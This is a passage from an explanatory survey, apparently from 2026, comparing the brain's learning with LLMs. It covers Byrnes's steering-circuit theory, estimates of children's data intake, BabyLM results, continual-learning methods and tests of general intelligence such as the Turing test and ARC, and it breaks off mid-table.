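If Ben is a friend (+1), the encounter is important (2) and he seems unhappy (−0.5), Ana's reward is −1, which gives her a reason to help him. If he is an enemy (−1), the reward is +1 and she enjoys his distress. The numbers are only illustrative, but one circuit could produce both compassion and spite in this way.

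The same circuit could make Ana want people to like her. Eye contact sets off the detectors strongly, and someone who makes eye contact with Ana is usually thinking about her. She would therefore get many of her rewards when other people feel good about her, and would learn to seek their approval.

Byrnes is very confident about the predictors but describes his account of the social circuits as speculative and oversimplified. There is some evidence that animals feel something like compassion. Rats will free a trapped rat, but only if they are friendly towards it. But Byrnes points out that they might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding, without modelling its feelings. The latest version of the paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still subtitled "a sketch". In Foresight Institute's *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, Byrnes said he had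 no good answer yet to which rewards would produce a sense of fairness or a desire for revenge.

### Many signals instead of one

Marblestone puts more weight on the number and timing of training signals. In Patel's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he suggests that evolution has produced many cost functions, which serve different brain areas, switch on at different stages of development, and together act as a curriculum. He says machine learning researchers prefer mathematically simple cost functions.

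Imprinting in goslings illustrates how a training signal might run on a schedule. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on something that looks roughly like a mother and then follows it around. Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* proposes that a crude visual detector trains a "mother" predictor during those three hours, after which the predictor's error signal drops to zero permanently. That would explain why some goslings keep following a boot or a box.

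Marblestone also suggests that each area of the cortex can learn to predict any of its inputs from any of the others. One area might predict sights from sounds, and another might predict whether the person is about to laugh. An LLM learns a single kind of prediction:

p(next token | all earlier tokens)

The cortex, on this view, would learn

p(any set of variables | any other set)

Ten variables allow about 58,000 questions of this kind, since each variable can be given, asked about, or ignored. A model that reads the same ten variables in order trains on only ten of these questions.

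In principle, an LLM's next-token probabilities are enough to make any other prediction about a text. To fill in two missing words in the middle of a sentence, an LLM could score every possible pair and choose the best. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion possible pairs, so in practice the LLM relies on learned shortcuts. Engineers already train some networks to fill in missing words or parts of images, and Marblestone accepts that more training of this kind might be enough. If so, reproducing the brain's flexible prediction would require a different training objective but not a new kind of network.

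| | Predicting text | Reward training for LLMs | The brain, on Byrnes's and Marblestone's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Error on the next token | Human preferences, or a program that checks answers | Perhaps hundreds or thousands of inborn signals, plus prediction errors |
| Timing | First | After text prediction | From birth, with some signals limited to certain ages |
| After training | Usually stops | Usually stops | Continues throughout life |

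The number of signals may be the least important difference, because a developer can easily combine many graders. The order of learning matters more, since an LLM learns to imitate people before rewards adjust what it does, whereas a baby gets rewards from the start. In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that a few wants keep control over an animal's much larger cognitive system, while the final round of training that makes an LLM helpful and harmless is easy to strip away. This durability is a good reason to study steering circuits if the aim is a machine with stable motives, but it has little to do with how well the machine can solve problems.

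### The evidence from neuroscience

Marblestone calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details", but several findings fit it. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits because a collection of specific inborn rules should need many specialised parts, while a general learner could have a fairly uniform design. But the hypothalamus has many other functions, so its variety doesn't show that it trains the cortex.

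The evidence that these regions produce social drives is better. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead mice to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another group of hypothalamic neurons that helps control mating.

Songbirds provide the best evidence that a brain can compute rewards from something it has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether a note was closer to the memorised song or further from it. A hardwired rule could not contain the older bird's song, so the reward must depend on memory, as Byrnes's theory requires. The same circuits suppress this error signal when the bird sings to a potential mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different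 compartments of the brain region where flies learn associations.

There is also evidence for simple inborn detectors. Lorenzi and Vallortigara (2021) reviewed behavioural studies in several species and found that animals automatically detect living things from cues such as a head-like region or a particular way of moving. The studies don't establish whether the detectors are in the brainstem or whether they train the cortex.

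Researchers disagree most about whether the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* lists the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins among those who would probably accept most of his view that it does. The psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum would probably reject it because they think evolution gave the mind specialised inborn abilities. Others compare the cortex to a network pretrained by evolution.

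Experiments with monkeys support both sides. In 2017 Margaret Livingstone's group at Harvard reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the patches of visual cortex that respond to faces, although they did develop patches for hands. This fits the view that the cortex learns its categories. The same group found that newborn monkeys already have an orderly map of the visual field across much of the visual cortex. Byrnes can count such a map as part of the layout, which his theory allows genes to determine. But if every inborn feature of the cortex counts as layout, no experiment could prove his theory wrong.

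Wack more directly opposes the idea that brains differ mainly in their training signals, since his four levels of vertebrate intelligence differ in architecture. He cites a rule for the density of ion channels in the cortex that holds in nine of ten mammal species. Humans, the exception, have fewer channels than the rule predicts, which Wack thinks frees energy for long-distance connections. The physical difference is real, but his account of how it affects intelligence is still a theory.

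Byrnes also admits that the difficulty of connecting inborn reactions to learned concepts could be a reason to reject his model. His predictors show that a solution is possible, but nobody has shown that the brain uses them for social feelings.

### What anyone has built

Nobody has built and tested a complete system of this kind. It would need a learner that starts from scratch and keeps learning, a large set of inborn signals, and predictors that connect the signals to learned concepts. Researchers have tested only small parts of such a system.

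Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman published the closest example in 2012. They gave a vision program a built-in cue that detects when one object makes another move. The object causing the movement is usually a hand, so the cue supplies training labels for learning what hands look like. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so once the program can find hands and faces, it can learn to tell where someone is looking. Each step trains the next, as Marblestone thinks happens in the brain, and nobody has to label the videos. But the program learned only about hands and gaze.

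Curiosity has a longer record in deep learning. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must take many correct steps before scoring any points, so an agent rewarded only for points learns very little. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. Their agent averaged about 8,200 points, compared with about 2,500 for the same learning method without the bonus and about 4,800 for an average person. This is good evidence that one brain-like drive can make a learner more capable. The bonus also worked in an ordinary deep network, so engineers can add such a drive without copying the rest of the brain.

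Byrnes is not trying to build the whole system. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he says he hopes attempts to copy the cortex's algorithm keep failing until there is a much better plan for making the result safe. His employer, Astera, also funds brain-inspired AI.

### Why Byrnes thinks LLMs will fall short

Byrnes thinks LLMs get most of their ability by imitating text. Training makes this imitation automatic by turning what people wrote directly into what the model writes, while people copy one another when they want to. He infers that LLMs can't get far beyond what people have already worked out, whereas human societies developed language, science and industry with nobody to copy. He predicts that neither reinforcement learning nor better software around the model will remove this limit.

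Byrnes's usual test for AGI is whether it could write a business plan, found a company and build it up over several years to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human help. He argues that LLMs are nowhere near this. No system has done it, though Fable 5.2's progress on the Remote Labor Index shows how quickly models are improving at shorter jobs. The test is very demanding as a measure of human-level intelligence, since hardly any individual person could pass it alone. It is fairer as a comparison between groups of people and groups of AI systems, which Byrnes also makes.

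The mathematical results of 2026 are a bigger problem for him. The Yang–Mills proof shows that LLMs can reach results that people have not. He can now defend only the narrower claim that they can't develop a deep new set of concepts and then build on it. In his thought experiment, an LLM is trained only on text from before linear algebra existed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its input. He predicts that it could not extend the subject, because it would start each new token from the same weights, which contain none of the necessary concepts, while a student's brain changes as she reads.

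Some of Byrnes's readers reply that the model could write explanations for itself, each building on the last, and that developers could periodically retrain it on its own notes. Byrnes thinks notes would not help a model that can't understand them. He expects someone to invent an AI that really learns continuously, but with a different learning algorithm. When he made the prediction, he knew of nobody who had run the linear algebra experiment. The 2026 proofs can't replace it, because the models that produced them had already trained on the relevant mathematics.

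His positive argument is a version of the existence proof that uses the cortex alone, and it can't show where LLM progress will stop. He also guesses that a brain-like AGI could train from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics chip, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research. No experiments support either figure. By his own account, dozens of theories of the cortex disagree, and simulations based on them are unimpressive toys.

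Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, by the writer Scott Alexander, argues that needing a new paradigm would not put AGI far off. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted T years has this chance of lasting at least s more:

T / (T + s)

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so there is a 50% chance of an equally big advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. This forecast is very rough, and the next advance may not produce AGI. He also points out that LLMs still improve with scale, so companies have little reason to switch yet.

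Byrnes would not object to the dates, since he expects brain-like superintelligence in perhaps 5 to 25 years. The year's results have not changed his view of LLMs either. In *My AGI safety research* (4 December 2026), he repeated that the cortex runs a different and more powerful learning algorithm than LLMs do.

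## Whether people really learn from less, and why

Byrnes, Hawkins and Sutton want to build very different things, but all three start from the observation that people learn a lot from little experience and keep learning for decades. People do learn from thousands of times fewer words than an LLM, but if you also count what a child sees and touches, the difference disappears, and children may even take in more data. The claim that people keep learning is better supported, although engineers made real progress in 2025 and 2026 on getting AI systems to do the same.

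### Counting words

The standard estimate, from the developmental psychologist Michael Frank's *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), is that a child hears between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, depending on how much the people nearby talk. A 20-year-old who also reads two or three books a week might have taken in 400 million words. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of about 350 million for the average college student.

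| Learner | Words or tokens | Compared with a well-read 20-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old | 6–60 million | 1/70 to 1/7 |
| Well-read 20-year-old | 400 million | 1 |
| HRM-Text | 40 billion | 100 times |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 1,250 times |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 9 trillion | 22,500 times |

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) calculates that a person hearing 30,000 words a day would need about 821,000 years to hear all of Llama's training text. Even HRM-Text, which is promoted for needing little training, used 100 times as much text as a keen reader reads.

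But the table compares learners that end up knowing different things. Llama can answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar, and nobody learns all that from 400 million words. A fairer comparison would measure how much text a model needs to learn what a five-year-old knows, which is roughly what the BabyLM competitions test.

### Counting the senses

LeCun argues that the table leaves out most of what a child takes in. A rough calculation shows why. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, so two eyes send about 2.5 megabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds:

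2.5 MB × 58 million ≈ 145 terabytes

Llama's 9 trillion tokens come to about 36 terabytes at four bytes each, so the child has received about four times as much data as the model. The words the child has heard would fill less than 300 megabytes if written down.

Touch adds less data than vision. The body has about 230,000 nerve fibres for touch, compared with about 2 million in the two optic nerves. If each touch fibre carried as much data as an optic nerve fibre, touch would add about 17 terabytes by age four. The true figure is probably much lower, since most of the skin isn't touching anything interesting at any given moment.

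The number of bits is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. A baby staring at the ceiling for an hour receives nine gigabytes, nearly all of it redundant. Text is much denser because someone has already decided what was worth writing down. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and become generally intelligent adults without any of those 145 terabytes, so it is hard to argue that the volume of visual data explains human learning.

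A better test is to give a machine the child's data and see what it learns. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) did this in *EgoBabyVLM*, using 863 hours of video from cameras worn by 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. They trained two common kinds of network that link images to language, and both scored near chance on tests of word meaning and grammar. The same kinds of network did nearly as well as a standard pretrained model when trained on a similar amount of captioned photographs.

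The difference lies in how well the words fit the pictures. Lin and colleagues measured how much better real pairs of speech and image match than randomly shuffled pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Captioned photographs scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193 and the children's videos 0.012. Parents say things like "did you sleep well?" while the child looks at a spoon. The child's data is therefore harder to learn from than a captioned photo collection, which makes it more impressive that children learn from it as well as they do.

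The experiment reproduces only part of childhood. The 863 hours amount to about 80 days of being awake, and the network watched a recording, whereas the child chose where to look and what to grab. Still, in 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child, and it learned to match some words with objects, so current methods can learn something from such data.

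Social feedback is the hardest part of a child's input to quantify. When a toddler points at a dog and says "ba", and her father says "yes, a dog", his words concern exactly what she is attending to, and there is no sensible way to convert that into bits. Researchers can test whether the words themselves are special, and they don't seem to be. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024) found that transcripts of speech to children are not uniquely good training data, and concluded that children learn more efficiently rather than from better data. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, likewise attributes the child's advantage to how children learn. But transcripts leave out the pointing and the timing, so these results don't rule out that interaction matters.

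### Evolution as a hidden training run

A common reply is that babies don't start from scratch. Evolution has been shaping nervous systems for more than 500 million years, so a fair comparison would be between an LLM's training and all of that evolution plus a childhood.

There is something to this, but the genome limits how much evolution could have passed on. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits:

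3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

To list the brain's 100 trillion synapses one by one, the genome would have to name the target neuron for each, and picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits:

100 trillion × 36 bits ≈ 450 terabytes

A list of the brain's connections would take about 580,000 times more information than the genome can hold, even if the whole genome described the brain. A shorter list is possible because neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, but even one bit per synapse would take 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

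A small animal's genome has room to list every synapse in its nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and listing their roughly 7,000 synapses would take about 7 kilobytes, while its genome holds about 25 megabytes.

In larger animals, the genome is too small to contain a wiring diagram, so it has to contain rules for growing one, such as "cells of this type connect to cells of that type nearby". Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and in a 2019 paper he argued that it is useful as well as restrictive, because a short set of rules has no room for the details of one ancestor's life and has to capture what was true for many generations. He also thinks much animal behaviour owes little to learning. A foal, for example, walks within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error.

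Zador's group turned the idea into an algorithm. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes how a small "genomic" network learns to reproduce the weights of a large network. Each neuron in the large network gets a barcode, and the small network takes two barcodes and outputs the weight between those neurons. Connecting 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others takes a million weights, but a genomic network with 10-bit barcodes and a middle layer of 50 units needs only about 1,050. In 2024 the group reported that large networks rebuilt this way performed well on simple image recognition before any further training, so a compact code can carry at least a simple innate skill. The method still relies on backpropagation to find the weights.

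The genome's small size weakens the comparison between evolution and LLM training. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes, as much as about 450 human genomes, so babies can't have inherited anything like a pretrained LLM. Their inheritance seems more like an architecture, a learning rule and a set of rewards. Engineers also supply these for LLMs, after decades of trial and error that isn't counted as training data.

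Innate structure could still be important, because the genome has room for many built-in biases. As a program, 775 megabytes would be enormous, and the code that defines and trains a transformer is tiny by comparison. The bottleneck fits equally well with Zador's emphasis on inborn behaviour and Byrnes's emphasis on a powerful general learner. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) concludes that AI systems with little data may do better with more built in. BabyLM has been testing such ideas since 2023.

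### BabyLM

BabyLM is an annual competition to train the best language model on a child-sized amount of text. The main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one allows 10 million. The larger limit is generous, because *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At that rate, hearing 100 million words takes at least 14 years.

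The organisers supply a collection of transcribed speech to children, children's books, film subtitles and simple Wikipedia articles, and entrants may use their own. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited each model to ten passes through its 100 million words.

The best-known test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a point if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and individual people score about 90%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model it reviewed reached 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% when trained on 100 million.

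That is close to human performance, and some 2025 entries came close to a 70-billion-weight Llama model on the same test. So an LLM doesn't need most of its trillions of words of training data to learn basic grammar.

Small language models do poorly on some harder grammar. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a child has to move the second "is", not the first. Children rarely hear examples that would settle which one moves, and the linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that they must therefore have inborn knowledge of grammar. By about age five, after some 50 million words, children have roughly adult grammar. Models trained on up to 100 million words barely beat chance on questions like this, and more text didn't help within that range. Bazin and colleagues conclude that small language models haven't refuted Chomsky's argument, though the failures don't prove him right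 either.

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, give the latest full set of official results. These are the scores on language tasks:

| 2025 track | Best new entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 10 million words | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Text and images | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Learning from a teacher model | 54.4 | 54.1 |

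The most popular idea was to imitate childhood by ordering the text from simple to complex. It didn't produce the best models in any of the first three years, and Bazin and colleagues found no consistent gain from it. Transcripts of speech to children didn't reliably help either. A GPT-2 model (an early LLM design) scored the same on BLiMP whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of these transcripts or of Wikipedia.

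The methods that worked came from ordinary engineering. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, still led the 100-million-word track a year later. It learns both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. Its success gives some support to Marblestone's suggestion that the brain gains from predicting anything from anything. But children hear sentences in order, so filling in blanks with the end of the sentence already visible is less like how they learn.

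The teacher track came closest to imitating social feedback. In its winning entry, a larger model scored the small model's stories for coherence, readability and creativity. The entry beat the baseline by 0.3 points but scored well below GPT-BERT, which had no teacher.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced a new track for 2026 in English, Dutch and Chinese. On 8 September a model from Zhejiang University led the public 10-million-word ranking with an overall score of 42.25, against 41.80 for the best entry from anyone else. An AI system called Qiushi Engine had done the research, from reading the literature to running the experiments. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the system rewrote passages more compactly to save words, and hid nearby clues so that the model had to use information from earlier in the text. Neither idea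 comes from the brain. The ten leading models that Yang, Zhu and colleagues compared scored between 36 and 41 on everyday physical reasoning, where guessing would score 37.5. In the 100-million-word track, models using a redesigned form of attention ranked sixth and seventh out of 55 when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared.

BabyLM is better evidence about child-like data than about brain-like designs, because few entrants copy the brain. One exception, BitMar, had a memory modelled on human episodic memory. It was the only new entry in the 2025 image track, and it scored below both baselines. But BitMar also stored its weights at very low precision to run on small devices, so the memory may not be why it scored lower.

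### Learning the next thing

A 20-year-old learning a new board game already knows what turns, pieces and winning are. LLMs also learn new tasks quickly after their initial training, so it is unfair to compare a person learning their tenth game with a network learning its first.

In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. The best models now match or beat typical people on some tests of this kind of learning.

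The mechanism that lets a transformer pick up a pattern from its input forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, according to research that Charpentier and colleagues cite. That is 6 to 12 times what a well-read 20-year-old has taken in. Five-year-olds can pick up patterns this way, but the BabyLM organisers found that models trained within the challenge's data limits couldn't do it reliably.

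Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, found a related difference. He fitted a model to parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. For a typical child, it comes down to

P / (1 − P) = (t / t₅₀)^κ

Here P is the chance that the child says a given word at age t, t₅₀ is the age at which half of children say it, and κ measures whether learning speeds up. If κ is 1, each month of hearing speech counts equally. If half of children say a word at 24 months, a third of one-year-olds would say it with κ at 1, but fewer than one in a thousand would with κ at 10.6, the lowest estimate in Frank's five datasets.

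Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and found values of κ around 1. Each extra batch of text helped the networks about equally, while the children learned more and more from each additional amount of speech. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can use "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

Part of the children's acceleration may come from physical maturing. One-year-olds find it hard to pronounce words, and parents reported only what children said. Children's memory and processing speed also improve with age. The rest may be learning to learn, as known words help a child to work out new ones. If maturing is the main cause, some part of brain development could be worth copying. If it is learning to learn, large LLMs already do a version of it, though they need far more data. Frank's data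 can't separate the two effects.

### Why networks forget

Kalamang also shows the limit of learning from the input, because Gemini loses the language once the grammar book is removed. Retaining the language would require changing the model's weights, which risks catastrophic forgetting.

A unit with two weights is enough to see the problem. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has to learn two things:

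- Task A: inputs (1, 1) should give 2.
- Task B: inputs (1, 0) should give 3.

Suppose the network has learned A with both weights at 1 and is then trained only on B. The second input is 0, so only w₁ changes, and it rises to 3. The network now gets B right but outputs 4 for A. Weights of 3 and −1 would satisfy both tasks, and training on A and B in alternation finds them. The network could have learned both tasks, and lost A only because the examples came in blocks. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found the same effect in 1989, when a network that had learned to add one to numbers largely lost this skill while learning to add two.

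The theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published in 1995, proposes that the brain solves this with two memories:

1. The hippocampus stores each new experience quickly, and keeps it separate from similar ones.
2. During rest and sleep, it replays recent experiences to the cortex.
3. The cortex changes a little with each replay, so new experiences arrive mixed with old ones and it can find weights that suit both.

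*Episodic looking* (2026) explains that a single memory would struggle both to build general knowledge, which requires averaging over a lot of experience, and to adapt quickly, which requires giving recent events more weight.

The evidence for replay is good. In sleeping rats, hippocampal cells that fired together while the animal explored tend to fire together again, and rats learn a maze more slowly if researchers interrupt the bursts of activity in which this happens. It is less certain that the cortex learns slowly. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues found that rats that had already learned which flavours went with which places could add a new pair in one trial, and that within two days the memory no longer depended on the hippocampus. McClelland later revised the theory with Dharshan Kumaran and Hassabis to allow the cortex to learn quickly when new facts fit existing knowledge.

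People forget too, but not completely. Harry Bahrick tested people who had studied Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. They lost a lot of their Spanish in the first few years, then kept much of the rest for decades.

### Continual learning since 2025

Engineers have three standard remedies for forgetting. The first copies the hippocampus fairly directly by storing old examples and mixing them into new training. Another approach protects important weights. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 and based partly on how synapses stabilise, adds a penalty to the loss:

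loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the weight's old value, Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect it. The remaining option is to store new knowledge separately, as Monty does, which is why it forgets so little.

Pretraining also reduces forgetting. The 2026 paper *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports this for robot control, and it cites studies of language models in which pretraining reduced forgetting without eliminating it. Earlier research mostly used small networks trained from scratch, so experiments like the 1989 one may make forgetting look worse than it is in large models.

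In a result from October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught an LLM new facts and then tested how well it still answered other general-knowledge questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, its score fell by 89%. Their method gives the model a large table of memory entries and changes only the few that the new facts use much more than ordinary text does. With this method, the model learned the facts equally well and its score fell by 11%. Changing a few separate entries resembles what the hippocampus is thought to do, though the rule for choosing them comes from search engines.

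Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal at MIT found in 2025 that reinforcement learning damages a model's old skills less than training on example answers does, even when the model learns the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model could already produce, so the model's behaviour changes less.

Byrnes's readers suggested that an LLM could write notes and retrain on them. In SEAL, another MIT project from 2025, a model wrote its own study material about a passage and then trained on it. Its score on questions about the passage, answered without seeing the text, rose from 33% to 47%. But it forgot earlier passages as the updates accumulated.

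Designs that borrow more from the brain have done less well so far. *The Art of Not Forgetting A Local Learning Architecture for Continual Learning* (2026) describes a network with competing memories and local learning rules, which learned 15 kinds of text one after another. It forgot much less than a transformer of the same size protected by elastic weight consolidation, but the transformer was substantially more accurate. Forgetting scores can make a weak learner look better than it is. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 40% to 39% has forgotten less than one that falls from 70% to 55%, but the second model is still more useful.

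Google's Titans, from early 2025, is closer to the mainstream. It adds a memory to a transformer, and the memory's weights change as the model reads, most of all when the input is surprising. Google's researchers based this on the way people remember surprising events. The model could handle texts of more than 2 million tokens. The changes help the model with the text it is reading, but they don't build up from one user's session to the next over months, as a new employee's knowledge does.

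The experiments on LLMs have mostly involved facts and short passages, which are easy to test. An employee who learns a job also gets better at judging what matters, and Epoch's staff found that models were weakest at this. Nobody has shown a model that improves its judgement through a year of ordinary work while keeping the skills it started with.

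## How to test for human-like general intelligence

Most proposed tests of general intelligence take an hour or less, so they can't show whether a system's judgement improves over a year. They measure narrower abilities, and people infer general intelligence from the score.

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, the lasting ability behind it. *AI Evaluation* (2014) makes a similar distinction, treating a task as a measuring instrument and an ability as a construct, something researchers infer from many measurements. A driving examiner watches 40 minutes of driving and infers that the candidate can drive. This works for people because human abilities are correlated in familiar ways. For example, someone who can explain tax law can nearly always count the chairs in a photograph. An LLM may be able to explain tax law but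 fail to count the chairs, so one good result is much weaker evidence of its other abilities than it would be for a person.

A system can do well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, for example because the answers were in its training data (contamination). It can also have the ability but do badly because something about the test prevents it from showing it.

### The Turing test

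In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. Both try to convince the judge that they are the person, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the idea, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023).

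Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the first three-way Turing test that a machine clearly passed. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Judges chatted with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes and then said which was the person. In some games, the LLMs also had a persona prompt to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a full stop.

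| Program | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

If judges couldn't tell the machine from the person, they would pick the machine as the human half the time. They picked Llama 56% of the time, which is close to that. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so they did notice a difference, but they misread it because GPT-4.5 fit their idea of how a person chats better than the real people did.

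In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. An LLM therefore has to hide much of what it can do, and would probably fail if it answered every question fully. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence.

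A Turing test that lasts a few minutes measures only how humanlike a machine seems in a short chat, and a longer test could reveal more. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass a version with two-hour interviews by 2029. A judge with even more time could teach the human and the machine a made-up card game and come back a week later to see who had improved.

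### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that didn't depend on human judges or on humans at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, described as a rule for choosing its next action from everything that has happened so far.
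- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight.
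- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose E has only two environments. In A, pressing the left button always gives a reward. In B, the rewarded button alternates between left and right, starting with left. If the shortest program takes 3 bits for A and 5 for B (real programs would be longer), their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. One agent presses left forever and scores 1 in A and 0.5 in B. Another loses a little reward by experimenting until it finds the pattern, and scores 0.9 in A and 0.8 in B.

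Stubborn agent: 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0.5 = 0.141

Learning agent: 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/32 × 0.8 = 0.138

The stubborn agent scores higher, but K depends on which computer runs the programs. On a machine with a built-in instruction for alternating, B might take 3 bits and A 5. The learning agent would then score higher, with 0.128 to the stubborn agent's 0.094.

Adding many more environments doesn't remove this problem. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that any agent a computer can run gets nearly the highest possible intelligence score if the reference computer is chosen to suit it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. Under that weighting, complex environments such as hiring people and raising children count for almost nothing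 in the sum.

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence (Υ) exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity (K) of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presents a prototype test that estimates Υ and reports results for several simple agents. The formula is useful mainly as a precise statement of what "general" could mean. It has no pass mark and doesn't measure how human-like an agent is.

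### Chollet's definition

An agent with the answers stored in advance would get as high a Υ as one that worked them out. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills avoids this problem. It is long in full, but it comes down roughly to

intelligence ≈ (skill reached × how unfamiliar the test situations are) / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks.

Suppose two players learn a new card game equally well. Anna starts with 100 units of relevant knowledge and plays 20 practice games worth 5 units each, for a total of 200. Ben starts with 50,000 units because he has read every card-game manual ever printed, and he needs only 10 practice games, for a total of 50,050. By Chollet's definition, which counts both knowledge and practice, Anna is about 250 times as intelligent as Ben. If only practice counted, Ben would be twice as efficient as Anna.

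Nobody knows how to measure an LLM's prior knowledge precisely, so Chollet tried to make it irrelevant by designing his ARC puzzles to need only what he calls core knowledge, which small children seem to have before they start school. They know that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, that things fall and bounce, and that some things act with a purpose. The puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols, so they don't directly reward general knowledge, but an LLM that has read many puzzle books may still score higher because it has seen similar problems.

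### Three versions of ARC-AGI

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) covers the history of the series up to this spring, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists scores up to 20 November.

| Version | Task | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
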